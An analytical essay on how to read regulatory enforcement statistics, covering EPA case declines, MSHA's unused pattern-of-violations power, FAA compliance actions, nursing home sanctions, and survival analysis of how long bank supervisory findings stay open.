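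The auditors left out 2006 because it would have exaggerated the decline. That year the EPA concluded many cases about air pollution from large livestock operations, and these cases made up 42% of its total. The number of cases opened would have fallen by 71% if measured from 2006.

The number of inspections is only a proxy for the number of violations. The auditors' count includes other monitoring, such as off-site checks, and some cases begin with a tip or a self-report. The EPA did not measure how many regulated organisations were out of compliance. Its inspectors may have opened fewer cases because they found fewer violations, because they dealt with more of them informally, or because they left more to the states, which do much of the enforcement of federal environmental law. The published counts are consistent with all of these explanations, which have very different implications for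 deterrence.

By contrast, penalties per inspection rose from about $5,400 in 2007 to $6,500 in 2018, and the median penalty more than tripled, from $2,556 to $8,949. These increases don't establish that the EPA became harsher, because the median would rise if the agency stopped pursuing small cases, even if the penalty for each kind of violation stayed the same.

The second audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Resource Constraints, Leadership Decisions, and Workforce Culture Led to a Decline* (2021), covers the same years and confirms the national decline, which extended across most EPA regions and statutes. Some published figures appear to disagree because the auditors measured changes in cases from 2007 but changes in staff and funding from 2006. Others differ because the EPA updates its database daily. The 2020 audit gives 10,687 inspections for 2018 in one place and 10,734 in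 another, using data extracted later, while the EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) gives 10,768. These differences are below 1% and don't affect the decomposition.

The penalty totals conflict more widely. The EPA lists about $90 million for 2017 and $455 million for 2018, while the auditors list $1.67 billion and $69 million. The EPA's figures for 2016 and 2019 are about 1.28 times the auditors', which is consistent with an adjustment for inflation. The same adjustment turns the auditors' 2018 total into roughly the EPA's 2017 figure, and the EPA's entries for 2018 and 2019 are both $454.65 million. The agency appears to have put two totals in the wrong columns and left out the total for 2017, the Volkswagen year. These apparent errors would distort any trend calculated from the table unless they were corrected first.

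### Why the EPA opened fewer cases

The EPA Office of Inspector General named shrinking resources as a main cause. Enforcement staff fell by 21% between 2006 and 2018 and funding by 18%, while economic growth and new laws gave the agency more to oversee. The EPA's leaders also chose to focus on the most serious cases and, in 2017, to defer more to state enforcement and put more emphasis on helping companies comply. The auditors thought that leaders had also influenced the culture of the enforcement workforce and, indirectly, its results.

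Cases opened fell more than twice as fast as staff, so staff numbers alone can't explain the trend. Cases opened per employee fell by about 39%. A shift to larger and more complicated cases could account for some of that drop, but so could a change in what managers wanted.

In response to the first audit, the EPA said that its programme uses many tools to achieve compliance and that states are the main enforcers. The argument would be more persuasive if the agency counted its use of those other tools. In 2021 the auditors recommended that it measure its informal enforcement and compliance assistance, but they and the agency had not agreed on a response when the audit came out. They had also not agreed on two recommendations about whether the EPA had enough staff to maintain a strong presence in the field.

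### The EPA's results for 2025 and 2026

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the EPA concluded 2,127 civil cases, the most in nine years. Nearly all of the increase over the previous year came from compliance orders, which carry no penalty.

| Type of conclusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance order, no penalty | 707 | 971 |
| Administrative penalty order | 1,084 | 1,107 |
| Civil court case | 60 | 49 |
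| Total | 1,851 | 2,127 |

Penalty orders fell from 59% of the total to 52%, and the number of court cases was the lowest in the ten years the EPA lists. More than 300 of the concluded cases concerned the service line inventories that water systems must submit under the rules on lead in drinking water. These similar cases may therefore have accounted for much of the increase, as the livestock cases did in 2006.

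The other headline figures can also mislead. The EPA assessed $652 million in penalties, but 69% came from one case against the truck maker Hino Motors; without it, the total was about $203 million. Monitoring activities rose by 11% to just over 14,000 because off-site checks increased by 43%, while on-site inspections fell by 4%. The EPA reports how many criminal cases it opened but not how many civil cases, where the earlier decline occurred.

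The missing figure matters because a case can take years to conclude. The EPA said most of the year's results came under the Trump administration, while former officials quoted by Bogardus (2026) credited the Biden administration. Both can be right, since a case can begin under one administration and end under the next. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative (EDGI), a research network critical of the Trump administration's environmental policy, found that 87% of the air pollution cases closed in 2025 had begun before President Trump took office.

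EDGI also reported that 71% of the cases the EPA both opened and settled in the administration's first year carried no penalty. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because cases that start and finish within a year are likely to be simple, and compliance orders probably make up a large share of them in any year. Comparing this figure with the same figure from the first year of earlier administrations would test for a change.

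Figures for fiscal 2026 are still partial. The EPA claims it concluded more than 2,300 civil cases in the administration's first year, which includes the early months of fiscal 2026. But EDGI's *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release* states that the agency opened far fewer administrative cases than it concluded. If so, the agency has been working through a backlog, and conclusions will fall once the older cases run out. The EPA released its 2025 results in March 2026, so full results for fiscal 2026 are unlikely before early 2027.

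Another critical assessment, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped*, compared 24 measures of enforcement over 20 years. Seven were at their lowest in 2025, and another seven had been lower only in the first year of the pandemic. Fewer inspections lead to fewer cases, and so to fewer penalties, which means the 14 low readings are not independent signs of decline. Still, they make it hard to accept the nine-year high in case conclusions as a sign of tougher enforcement.

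### A power the mine regulator never used

The EPA at least imposed its ordinary penalties throughout. MSHA had a far stronger sanction but did not use it for decades. Its pattern-of-violations power, which Congress created in 1977, allows immediate withdrawal orders at mines with a record of serious violations. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) traces the power's history.

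MSHA took nearly 13 years to issue a rule for applying the power, and the rule added two restrictions that the law did not require. MSHA would count only citations that had become final after any appeal, and it would warn an operator of a potential pattern before issuing a notice. Some commenters predicted that operators would contest every serious citation to delay the sanction. For the next 17 years, MSHA's districts reviewed mines in their own ways and never put one on pattern status.

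In 2007 MSHA began to screen mines by computer, and the auditors traced the results of its five screenings up to 2009.

| Stage | Mines |
|---|---|
| Met the screening criteria | 89 |
| Received a warning | 68 |
| Recommended by district managers for a notice | 9 |
| Received a notice | 1 |
| Faced enforcement of the notice | 0 |

Of the 21 mines that met the criteria but received no warning, managers left out 10 because they had limited the number of mines to save staff time, in one screening to one per field office and three per district. The other 11 had closed, had already improved after an earlier warning, or no longer qualified after an appeal. At the next stage, a warned mine could avoid a notice by cutting its rate of serious violations by 30% or to the national average. Nine did not improve enough to satisfy their district managers. For six of them, department lawyers or the review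 commission changed some of the citations, in one case after MSHA had issued the notice. MSHA gave one new owner more time and excused two mines for reasons such as better training.

On April 5, 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Eight days later, MSHA discovered that a programming error had kept the mine off its latest list of potential offenders. Being on the list would normally have led to a warning and an inspection of the whole mine to check for improvement, though nobody can say whether that would have prevented the deaths.

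The auditors reported three logic errors in the screening program. When they corrected these and ran the program on data from May 2010, it selected 21 mines instead of 17, adding five and dropping one. They could not tell which mines MSHA had missed in its actual screenings, because the agency had not saved the data as it stood at the time. Archiving the data behind each calculation is an easy precaution for anyone building a similar indicator.

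Managers recommended a notice for only 9 of the 68 warned mines, so the warnings may have worked without the sanction, but the mines might also have improved without a warning. MSHA had picked them after unusually bad periods, and a mine's violations tend to fall after such a period whatever the regulator does. Of the 10 mines that avoided a warning because of the quotas, 8 later had a lower rate of serious citations and orders. Inspectors had continued to visit those 10 mines often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a warning, but it gives little reason to credit the warnings with the improvement.

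MSHA replaced the rule in 2013 and dropped both restrictions, so it could count citations still under appeal and issue a notice without a prior warning. But the 2019 audit of mine penalties found that MSHA had issued no notices since 2014. The number of notices alone doesn't show whether mines had improved or the agency had again lost interest. To settle this, MSHA would have to publish how many mines met its criteria each year and why each one received no notice.

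### When penalties fall by design

A regulator may also impose fewer penalties because it has decided that other responses work better. Since 2015 the FAA has told its inspectors to respond to many violations with a "compliance action", such as counselling, training or a change in procedures, as long as the violator is willing and able to comply. Inspectors must still refer intentional or reckless conduct for legal enforcement, along with violations that create an unacceptable risk and failures to complete a promised correction. The FAA reasons that most violations come from honest mistakes and flawed procedures, and that people who fear punishment hide information that could prevent an accident.

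Ali Bahrami, the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, said in a speech prepared for an air cargo forum two years after the change that enforcement actions had fallen by 70%, according to Flight Safety Foundation. He said the FAA had corrected more than 8,000 safety issues through compliance actions and called the policy an "overwhelming success".

If this is right, the penalty ratio falls as safety improves. It could also fall because airlines that no longer fear a fine report more of their own violations, which increases the denominator even if they commit no more than before. But the 8,000 corrections only measure activity, and a regulator that had become reluctant to penalize airlines could produce the same two numbers.

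GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) gives counts for seven FAA offices that add up to about 9,100 enforcement actions in fiscal 2012 and 2,700 in 2019, a fall of 71%. Most of the fall was in the office that oversees airlines and pilots, which went from 4,998 actions to 881. However, the FAA counts warning letters and letters of correction as enforcement actions, along with fines and suspended certificates. The letters fell from more than 6,000 a year to fewer than 2,000, while legal actions declined only slightly. The FAA had mostly replaced letters with counselling and training, so the 71% figure greatly overstates the decline in punishment.

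The median fine stayed at around $5,000 to $6,000, and the median suspension lengthened from 60 days to 90. Both fit the FAA's claim that it was saving legal enforcement for the more serious cases.

None of this showed whether violators behaved better after counselling than after a warning letter, and GAO found that the FAA could not tell. Nobody was in charge of the programme across the agency. Individual offices kept their own data, and no one regularly combined them. Of eight offices, three had begun to evaluate the programme, two planned to and three had no plans to. Of the three without plans, one said the FAA had not told it to evaluate the programme, and another said it already understood the benefits.

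Officials instead cited examples and a continuing fall in fatal accidents, which they attributed partly to the programme. Most of the industry associations and other organisations that GAO interviewed also approved of it. Their experience is useful evidence on whether airlines had become more open with the FAA, but organisations that face fewer penalties can be expected to like the change. Fatal accidents in American aviation were already rare and declining, so they are a poor test of a new response to minor violations.

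The GAO report also mentions a contrary case, described by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, in which one airline's maintenance provider failed to complete required inspections for 20 months while FAA inspectors issued compliance actions. The FAA's guidance called for a stronger measure when a company would not or could not fix a problem, but the agency did not take one. If counselling works, violators who receive it should reoffend less often than those who received letters before 2015, and those who do reoffend should face stronger action. One FAA office had started to calculate its rate of repeat offending, but the 2024 audit found that inspectors overseeing Boeing could not search for similar earlier cases.

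The FAA accepted GAO's three recommendations and has since carried them out. According to GAO, by 2021 the agency had created an executive council to oversee the programme, and by 2022 it had resumed central data collection. In May 2025 the FAA gave GAO evidence of four years of annual assessments, and an internal order now requires such a report every year, including trends in noncompliance. GAO closed the last recommendation on that basis. The FAA can now judge whether its policy works, but because the assessments are internal, outsiders cannot check the result for themselves.

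### What the 1% figure covers

One of the lowest penalty ratios in the audit literature comes from nursing homes. GAO's *Infection Control Deficiencies Were Widespread and Persistent in Nursing Homes* (2020) found that the federal regulator carried out enforcement for 1% of infection prevention and control deficiencies classed as not severe from 2013 to 2017. Infection control deficiencies include poor hand hygiene and failure to isolate sick residents. The figure is easy to misquote as a rate for all minor violations, and a May 2020 Associated Press story carried in Local 10's *Watchdog cites persistent infection lapses in nursing homes* reported it without the limit to infection control.

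Inspectors labelled about 99% of infection control deficiencies "not severe" each year, meaning that they found no actual harm and no immediate jeopardy to residents. The restriction to "not severe" therefore excludes very few of these deficiencies. One such deficiency was at a California home where a nursing assistant kept working through at least two days of fever, diarrhoea and coughing.

CMS, the federal regulator, imposed no sanction for 67% of these deficiencies. For another 31%, it imposed a sanction that never took effect, probably in most cases because the home corrected the problem before the deadline. The penalty ratio was therefore 1% counting only sanctions that took effect, or 32% counting all that were announced. The lower figure is a better measure of deterrence, because a home that can cancel a sanction by complying late loses little by waiting for an inspector. The threat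 of a sanction may still have prompted the correction.

CMS could defend the low rate the same way as the FAA, by arguing that minor lapses call for correction, not punishment. That defence holds only if the corrections last. GAO found that 13,299 homes, 82% of those inspected, had at least one infection control deficiency over the five years, and that 48% of these had one in consecutive years. GAO called this an indicator of persistent problems.

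The 48% is close to what chance would produce. Inspectors cited about 40% of homes each year. If every home had an independent 40% chance of a citation each year, about 47% of the homes with any citation would have had one in consecutive years. The evidence of persistence is at the extremes. About 18% of homes had no citations in all five years, compared with about 8% expected by chance, and about 2.5%, or 411 homes, were cited every year, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For those 411 homes in particular, correction without a sanction was evidently not enough to prevent further citations.

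## Time taken to close findings

If findings stay open longer every year, firms may have learned that delay is safe. A company that puts off a $1 million repair for two years, with an 8% annual cost of capital, saves about $143,000 in present value, and it keeps the saving unless the regulator escalates. Nursing homes also benefited from later deadlines, because they could cancel a pending sanction by correcting their deficiencies before the deadline.

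Time to close measures this delay, but it can mislead because it also lengthens when a regulator runs short of inspectors and shortens when a regulator stops asking for repairs. The most detailed evidence comes from American banking, where GAO has estimated closing times at all three federal regulators.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that belong to its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other insured state-chartered banks. Their examiners record weaknesses as "supervisory concerns", often called "matters requiring attention". These are findings in a loose sense, since an examiner can criticise a risky practice that breaks no specific rule.

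The length of a finding depends on which dates an analyst picks. Here is an invented example.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The regulator issues the finding, with a deadline in month 6 |
| 5 | The firm asks for more time, and the regulator moves the deadline to month 12 |
| 11 | The firm reports that it has finished the repair |
| 16 | The regulator checks the repair and finds it adequate |
| 22 | The regulator closes the finding, satisfied that the repair has lasted |

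The firm said it had resolved this finding after 11 months. Verification came at 16 months and formal closure at 22. The firm missed the original deadline by five months but met the extended one a month early.

Extending a deadline raises the share of findings that close on time, but it doesn't reset a count of days from the date of issue. The on-time share also depends on how long the original deadline was. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (November 2024) reports that, in a sample of FDIC findings, large banks promised a correction within a median of 202 days and small banks within 105. A large bank could therefore take almost twice as long as a small one and still be on time.

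Measuring closure time from the date a finding is issued leaves out the time the regulator took to issue it. The Federal Reserve expects its examiners to send their conclusions to a large bank within 60 days of the end of an examination. GAO found that 71 of 160 letters and reports to one large bank missed this target, by a median of 28 days.

A finding can also stay open long after the bank has fixed the problem. OCC examiners keep a finding open until they have confirmed that the correction will last. The Federal Reserve's inspector general examined 15 findings at 13 large banks in *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up on Safety and Soundness Findings* (2026). Six came from annual reviews that compared several banks. For five of those six, staff took several months to close the finding after the bank submitted evidence of its repair, mostly because they waited for the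 next annual review. Those delays don't show whether the bank was willing to comply.

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve issued principles that changed how its staff decide whether to close a finding. They now test a bank's fix themselves only if the bank's internal audit department is rated unsatisfactory. At other banks, they review the internal auditors' work. This should shorten the time to close findings even if banks fix problems no faster, and it makes the closing date depend more on the bank's own assessment. An official told the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General that examiners assess internal audit departments roughly every three years, and the office suggested doing so more often.

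Recording the date a firm reports a repair separately from the date staff verify it would show which side caused a delay. The Federal Reserve's tracking system made this difficult. Staff had to collect the dates by hand when a senior officer asked how long they took to verify repairs.

### Why open findings must count

Many agencies would calculate time to close by averaging only the findings they closed during the year. This can make a regulator look faster when it is slowing down. Suppose half of a regulator's findings are easy and close in 4 months, while the other half are hard and close in 20, for an average of 12 months. If the regulator stops pursuing the hard ones, the average falls to 4 months, even though half of its findings now stay open indefinitely. If a new director later clears the backlog, the average will jump that year, making the regulator look slower because it closed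 the old findings.

We know how long an open finding has lasted so far, but not how long it will take to close, a problem statisticians call censoring. Leaving open findings out discards the slowest ones, and treating them as if they closed today makes them look shorter than they will turn out to be. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, avoids both errors by counting each open finding for as long as it has been observed.

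Suppose a regulator issued ten findings over three years. Five have closed, after 3, 5, 6, 12 and 20 months. The other five are still open, after 8, 10, 15, 24 and 30 months. The closed findings took a mean of 9.2 months to close and a median of 6. If the open ones all closed today, the mean for all ten would be 13.3 months.

The method works through the closing times in order. At each one it asks what fraction of the findings that had lasted that long closed at that point, and it multiplies together the fractions that stayed open:

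share still open after time t = product of (1 − d ÷ n) over every closing time up to t

where n is the number of findings under observation and still open just before that time, and d is the number that closed.

| Month | Open just before (n) | Closed (d) | Fraction staying open | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
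| 12 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 56% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 37% |

Between months 6 and 12, n falls from 8 to 5 because one finding closed in month 6 and two others have been open for only 8 and 10 months. Nobody yet knows whether those two will still be open at 12 months, so they count in the first three rows but not in later ones. A graph of the last column is a survival curve, which starts at 100% and steps down with each closure.

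The curve falls below 50% at month 20, so the estimated median is 20 months, more than three times the median of the closed findings. This estimate is rough because there are so few cases. The curve's last step is based on three findings, and the data don't extend past month 30.

The method assumes that findings that drop out would have closed at the same rate as those that remain. This is reasonable if they drop out only because the data end on a certain date. The method also combines old and new findings in one curve, which can hide a recent change. To see whether a regulator is slowing down, an analyst should draw a separate curve for each year's newly issued findings and compare them at the same age, for example by the share still open after 12 months.

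### How long bank findings stay open

GAO applied a closely related technique, the life table method, to the three bank regulators' findings because many were still open when it received the data. This method groups time into intervals instead of recalculating the estimate at each closure. In a note to the report, GAO explains that a median based only on closed findings would come from a potentially biased sample.

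The estimates cover findings issued from January 2018 to May 2023, except in the last column, which starts in July 2020. The figures in the bottom row, except the OCC's, are what remains after subtracting the others.

| | OCC | Federal Reserve | FDIC, continuously examined banks | FDIC, other banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 6,775 | 6,866 | 3,793 | 1,553 |
| Closed within 2 years | 72% | 72% | 80% | 89% |
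| Closed in year 3 | 12% | 15% | 14% | 6% |
| Closed in year 4 | 4% | 8% | 2% | Not yet observable |
| Open for longer | 12% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

The FDIC's closing times can't be fairly compared with those of the other regulators, though they appear the shortest. The FDIC continuously examines its larger, more complex or riskier banks. For its other banks, which are mostly small, the figures cover only the more serious findings, known as matters requiring board attention, because the FDIC had no central record of its milder recommendations.

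The 12% is an estimate of the share of OCC findings that will stay open for more than four years. Most of the 6,775 findings were less than four years old when the data ended, so taking 12% of them does not give the number that had already been open that long. In the oldest group GAO could count directly, the findings the OCC issued in 2018, about 9% were still open in May 2023, at 26 banks.

Four years is a long time by the OCC's own standard. At the time of GAO's audit, OCC policy favoured stronger action when a bank's deficiencies had continued for generally more than three years, particularly if the bank had made too little progress. The OCC has since replaced its enforcement manual, in August 2026, according to an OCC bulletin (2026).

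About 16% of OCC findings stayed open for more than three years. Of the findings still open after two years, 43% closed during the third year, but only 25% of those still open after three years closed during the fourth. At the Federal Reserve, the corresponding rate rose from 54% in the third year to 62% in the fourth. If the three-year mark had put pressure on banks, the OCC's closing rate might have risen too.

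The closing rate can also fall without anyone becoming more lenient, because as the easy findings close, those left are increasingly the hard ones. The OCC findings that stayed open longest mostly concerned commercial credit, bank-wide governance, and information technology, and examiners told GAO that bank-wide and technology problems take longer to fix.

About half of the 2018 findings still open in May 2023 were linked to an enforcement action, so a finding's age alone doesn't show that it was neglected. The other half had no such link, though they were more than a year past the three-year mark. In its sample, GAO identified no case where examiners had not escalated a finding that appeared to meet the OCC's criteria for escalation. However, the sample excluded information technology, one of the areas where findings stayed open longest.

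### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on March 10, 2023, after a rush of withdrawals. Its assets had almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, and its examiners had criticised it for years. According to GAO's earlier *Bank Supervision* report (March 2024), the bank had 17 open findings at the end of 2019, three of them about liquidity and risk management, the weaknesses that later contributed to its failure. In its own review, the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, counted 31 open findings when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks.

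The number of open findings may have risen from 17 to 31 because the bank was correcting problems more slowly, because the Federal Reserve was issuing more findings, or both. The Federal Reserve issued 34 findings to the bank in 2021 and 2022, compared with 24 in 2018 and 2019. Separating the two causes would require the opening and closing dates of each finding.

The delay in escalation is easier to establish. The Federal Reserve started work on an informal enforcement action in the summer of 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023), testimony given two months after the failure, puts the start in August, while both of GAO's 2024 reports put it in July. The testimony also puts the downgrade of the bank's ratings in June, while the November 2024 report puts it in August.

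The OCC's policy was to present a proposed enforcement action to a bank within 180 days of starting the examination that led to it, whenever possible. Even counted from the end of August, when the Federal Reserve was already preparing its action, 180 days would have run out before the failure. The Federal Reserve aimed to prepare routine actions within 50 days and had no time limit for complex ones. But unlike the OCC, it must coordinate with state regulators, and it told GAO that it cannot commit them to a deadline.

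The FDIC was no quicker at Signature Bank, which failed two days later. In 2018 it recommended that the bank improve its liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan, and several of these recommendations were still open in March 2023. The FDIC issued an enforcement action the day before the bank closed.

When a bank fails, its open findings are never fixed. Recording them as closed on the date of failure will make the regulator look faster at resolving findings, so failure should have its own code in the data. Two banks are too few to show whether long-open findings can predict a failure.

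### Fixed triggers or examiners' judgment

GAO thought the Federal Reserve's instructions might have contributed to the delay. The instructions listed ten factors for examiners to consider when deciding whether to escalate, including the number of open findings and how much the issues mattered to the bank's safety. But they did not specify how many findings or which issues would warrant escalation. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners mostly described the procedures as clear and easy to apply, yet they had not escalated in time. One examiner wanted to know when to consider escalation if a bank had corrected only part of a problem.

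GAO therefore recommended measurable criteria. It also asked Congress to consider requiring early action based on signs other than a bank's capital. Regulators must already intervene when capital, a bank's financial cushion, runs low, but capital can look healthy until shortly before a bank fails. Ten weeks before Silicon Valley Bank failed, its holding company had a main capital ratio of 12%, above the average for banks of its size.

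Federal Reserve officials replied that their approach was meant to give examiners discretion to adapt to each bank's circumstances, and that specific criteria might limit how examiners could respond to a new kind of risk. FDIC officials added that the warning signs from past crises might not be relevant in the next one. The Federal Reserve also told GAO that automatic triggers can backfire. If regulators punish a bank for falling below a minimum level of liquid assets, the bank may refuse to use those assets in the emergencies they are meant for.

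These are good objections to triggers that depend on a particular financial ratio, but much weaker ones to a trigger based on the age of a finding. An examiner has already used judgment to identify the problem, and the bank has had time to correct it, so the only remaining question is how long a finding may stay open. A fixed limit works for both new and old kinds of risk.

In August 2023 the FDIC adopted a policy requiring examiners to consider escalating any finding that a bank had repeated or left uncorrected after one examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to. GAO concluded that this policy would have forced examiners to consider escalation at Signature Bank as early as 2019, though they might still have decided against it. The FDIC could not easily check whether examiners followed the policy, because it had no central record of its milder recommendations.

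An age limit gives an examiner whose finding is close to the limit a reason to accept a doubtful repair or to replace the old finding with a new one. An unusual number of closures just before the limit would be a sign of this.

The Federal Reserve agreed with GAO's recommendation in 2024 and began to revise its framework.

### Late verification in mines

Auditors and the mine regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), disagreed about whose delay the closing times measured. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Can Improve How Violations Are Issued, Terminated, Modified, and Vacated* (2021) reported that MSHA verified the correction of more than 215,000 of 706,000 violations only after the deadline. The law firm Ogletree Deakins gives the exact figures as 218,354 of 706,007, or 31%, for January 2013 to September 2019. The auditors warned that late verification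 could leave miners exposed to hazards.

MSHA objected that the auditors had treated every unverified correction as if it had never been made. If an operator repairs a conveyor guard on time but the inspector comes back two weeks late, the record shows an overdue violation even though nobody was in danger.

MSHA was right about what the figure can show, because a termination date only establishes that the operator made the repair some time before the inspector confirmed it. If the inspector confirmed it by the deadline, the operator must have been on time. So at most 31% of the violations remained uncorrected past their deadlines, and the true share could be far lower. The 31% measures how often MSHA had not confirmed a repair by the deadline. The auditors were entitled to criticise the agency for that, since MSHA doesn't know whether miners are safe until it checks.

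Inspectors can issue a withdrawal order when they return and find a hazard uncorrected. These orders would be the best evidence of operators' own delay, and dividing them by all violations would give a minimum for the share that operators corrected late. But according to Brian Hendrix, in the trade magazine *Coal Age*, the auditors found that MSHA did not issue the orders consistently or promptly, so this minimum is unreliable.

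The Department of Labor OIG also found that deadlines for correcting violations varied widely and were longer than necessary, and that inspectors had extended them without justification. MSHA objected that the auditors had shown the shortest and longest deadlines without saying how common they were. Ogletree Deakins later reported that mine operators were getting shorter deadlines and fewer extensions because of the criticism. If so, the share of overdue violations could have risen even though hazards were being corrected sooner, because a ten-day repair that met a two-week deadline would be late under a one-week deadline. Measuring correction time from the date of issue would avoid this problem.

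### Findings that close without a repair

A closing date may also mean that the regulator withdrew the finding. MSHA vacated 12,278 of the 736,000 violations in the auditors' wider set. Vacating is proper when an inspector made a mistake, but Hendrix reports that more than 20% of these entries gave no reason or a vague one, such as "issued in error". The Federal Reserve also closes findings that it considers no longer relevant.

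In 2026 the bank regulators changed the standard for what counts as a finding and began applying the new standard to findings that were already open.

The OCC and the FDIC published their rule in the *Federal Register* (2026) on September 1, and it took effect on November 2. Examiners may now issue a matter requiring attention only if a bank has broken a banking law or departed from prudent practice. The departure must have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be one that could reasonably be expected to harm them or to cause a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Weaknesses that fall short of this become "supervisory observations", which a bank is free to ignore. Examiners may not track whether a bank acts on an observation, beyond their normal examination records, and may not turn it into a formal finding merely because the bank has declined to act for several years.

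The agencies argued that examiners and banks had been spending too much time on policies, procedures and paperwork, and that a narrower standard would focus them on the risks that can make a bank fail. They also pointed out that examiners often kept findings open after a bank had fully fixed the problem, to see whether the fix would last, and that this inflated the number of open findings. The OCC expects to issue fewer findings and to save banks more than $100 million a year.

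Opponents replied that weak policies and controls are often the first sign of financial trouble. The agencies rejected this as inconsistent with their experience and argued that the new standard would have let examiners criticise Silicon Valley Bank for its exposure to rising interest rates.

The case of Silicon Valley Bank gives each side some support. Of the 68 findings that the Federal Reserve issued to the bank from 2018 to 2023, GAO classed only 15 as concerning liquidity or risk management, which fits the argument that important warnings can get lost among lesser ones. But examiners did issue those 15 warnings and then failed to escalate in time. The new rule makes escalation harder to justify by a bank's delay alone. According to the *Federal Register*, a bank's mere failure to correct a matter requiring attention is not an unsafe or unsound practice, the legal ground for many enforcement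 actions. The agency has to show that the underlying problem is itself such a practice, however long the bank has left it uncorrected.

The rule also affects older findings. The FDIC is abolishing its two previous categories, and Consumer Finance Monitor quotes an FDIC letter saying it will redesignate outstanding items under the new standard where appropriate or close them. *FDIC, OCC Redefine 'Unsafe or Unsound Practices' and Raise Bar for MRAs*, by the law firm Cooley, says the FDIC has finished reviewing these items and will tell each bank the result. Some will become "other violations", which the bank must still correct. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reported that the OCC began a similar review in February 2026.

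The Federal Reserve, which is not a party to the rule, has been reviewing its own findings since February 2026. By the end of March it had closed many that banks had fully corrected, and closed or downgraded others that did not fit its new principles, according to its *Supervisory Developments*.

Such a review can change a trend line without any firm repairing anything. Among the ten invented findings, for example, the regulator could decide that those open for 15, 24 and 30 months no longer meet its standard, and close them.

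| | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Findings still open | 5 | 2 |
| Mean length of closed findings | 9.2 months | 14.4 months |
| Kaplan–Meier median | 20 months | 15 months |
| Estimated share open after 30 months | 37% | 0% |

The regulator looks slower on the simple average than on the survival curve. Three of the oldest findings were never corrected, although the curve makes it look as if firms correct every finding within 30 months.

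An analyst can limit this distortion by recording why each finding was closed, such as verified repair, withdrawal in error, change of standard or failure of the firm, and reporting the share closed for each reason. Treating the three reclassified findings as censored would restore the median to 20 months. But this assumes that they would have closed at the same rate as the others, and the regulator did not choose them at random.

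Even if the codes were perfect, findings from before and after November 2, 2026 would belong in separate series. The newer findings should be more serious on average, so they may take longer to correct. The FDIC could help connect the two series by publishing how it reclassified each outstanding finding, with bank names removed. That would show which older findings meet the new standard, but only among those still open at the time of the review.

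The number of open findings at the Federal Reserve was already falling before its review. At the end of 2025, 1,007 were open at community banks, 154 at regional banks and 457 at the largest institutions. The Fed's new principles had been in force since October, and American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* described their effect on the numbers as unclear. Counts for 2026 will be even harder to interpret, because they will reflect repairs, reclassifications and a higher threshold for new findings.

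### The auditors' own open findings

Auditors' recommendations can also stay open for years. The 2021 mine audit made ten, and MSHA generally agreed with all of them. In April 2026, the federal website Oversight.gov still listed five as open, based on information from the Department of Labor OIG. One is for MSHA to reduce late verification and to stop extending deadlines without a specific reason. Another is for MSHA to check periodically whether inspectors verify corrections by the deadline. A third, still open in June, is for MSHA's software to warn inspectors when a deadline looks too long.

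These entries have the same ambiguity that MSHA complained about. An open recommendation may mean that the agency has done nothing, or that it has acted but the auditors have not yet accepted the evidence. The listing also omits closing dates for the other five, so it can't be used to draw a survival curve.

GAO avoids censoring by measuring the share of recommendations implemented after a fixed time. In a June 2026 letter to the FDIC, it reported that agencies across the government had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, and that the FDIC had implemented 80%. Every recommendation has had the same five years, so a slow agency cannot improve its score by leaving the difficult ones open. However, a slowdown beginning in 2026 would not fully appear in the figures until 2031.

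## Settlements without admission of fault

The share of cases settled without admission of fault is a poor measure of enforcement credibility. Critics see a high share as a sign of weakness, because a firm can treat the payment as a business expense, but settling is often the quickest way for a regulator to close a case. How regulators respond when firms break their settlements is more revealing, though much harder to find out.

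### What an admission changes

A settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets, typically starts with the defendant signing a document that sets out the terms. If the case is in court, the SEC then asks a judge to enter a judgment on those terms. Otherwise it issues its own order. Either way, as the SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains, the agency gives up its chance to obtain findings of fact. The allegations that the public can read are therefore unproved.

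Other agencies settle by consent order, in which a firm avoids a hearing by agreeing to stop a violation and usually to pay a penalty or take corrective steps. The criminal counterpart is a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors charge a company but agree to drop the charge if it meets certain conditions for a set period. In a non-prosecution agreement, they typically file nothing in court. Criminal agreements can contain an admission, as Boeing's did in 2021, so an analyst has to read the terms to see whether one is included.

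When a firm settles without admitting fault, investors or customers who sue it have no admission to use as evidence and must prove the violation themselves. The public also has only an unproven allegation about what happened, without the firm's confirmation.

An admission of fault may count against a firm that offends again, but a regulator can achieve much the same effect through the terms of a settlement. The US Department of Transportation (DOT), which enforces airline passengers' rights, can defer part of a penalty and collect it only if the airline breaks certain rules again within a set period. According to GAO's *Aviation Consumer Protection* (2020), these deferred amounts made up slightly over 20% of the penalties DOT assessed for consumer violations from 2008 to 2019.

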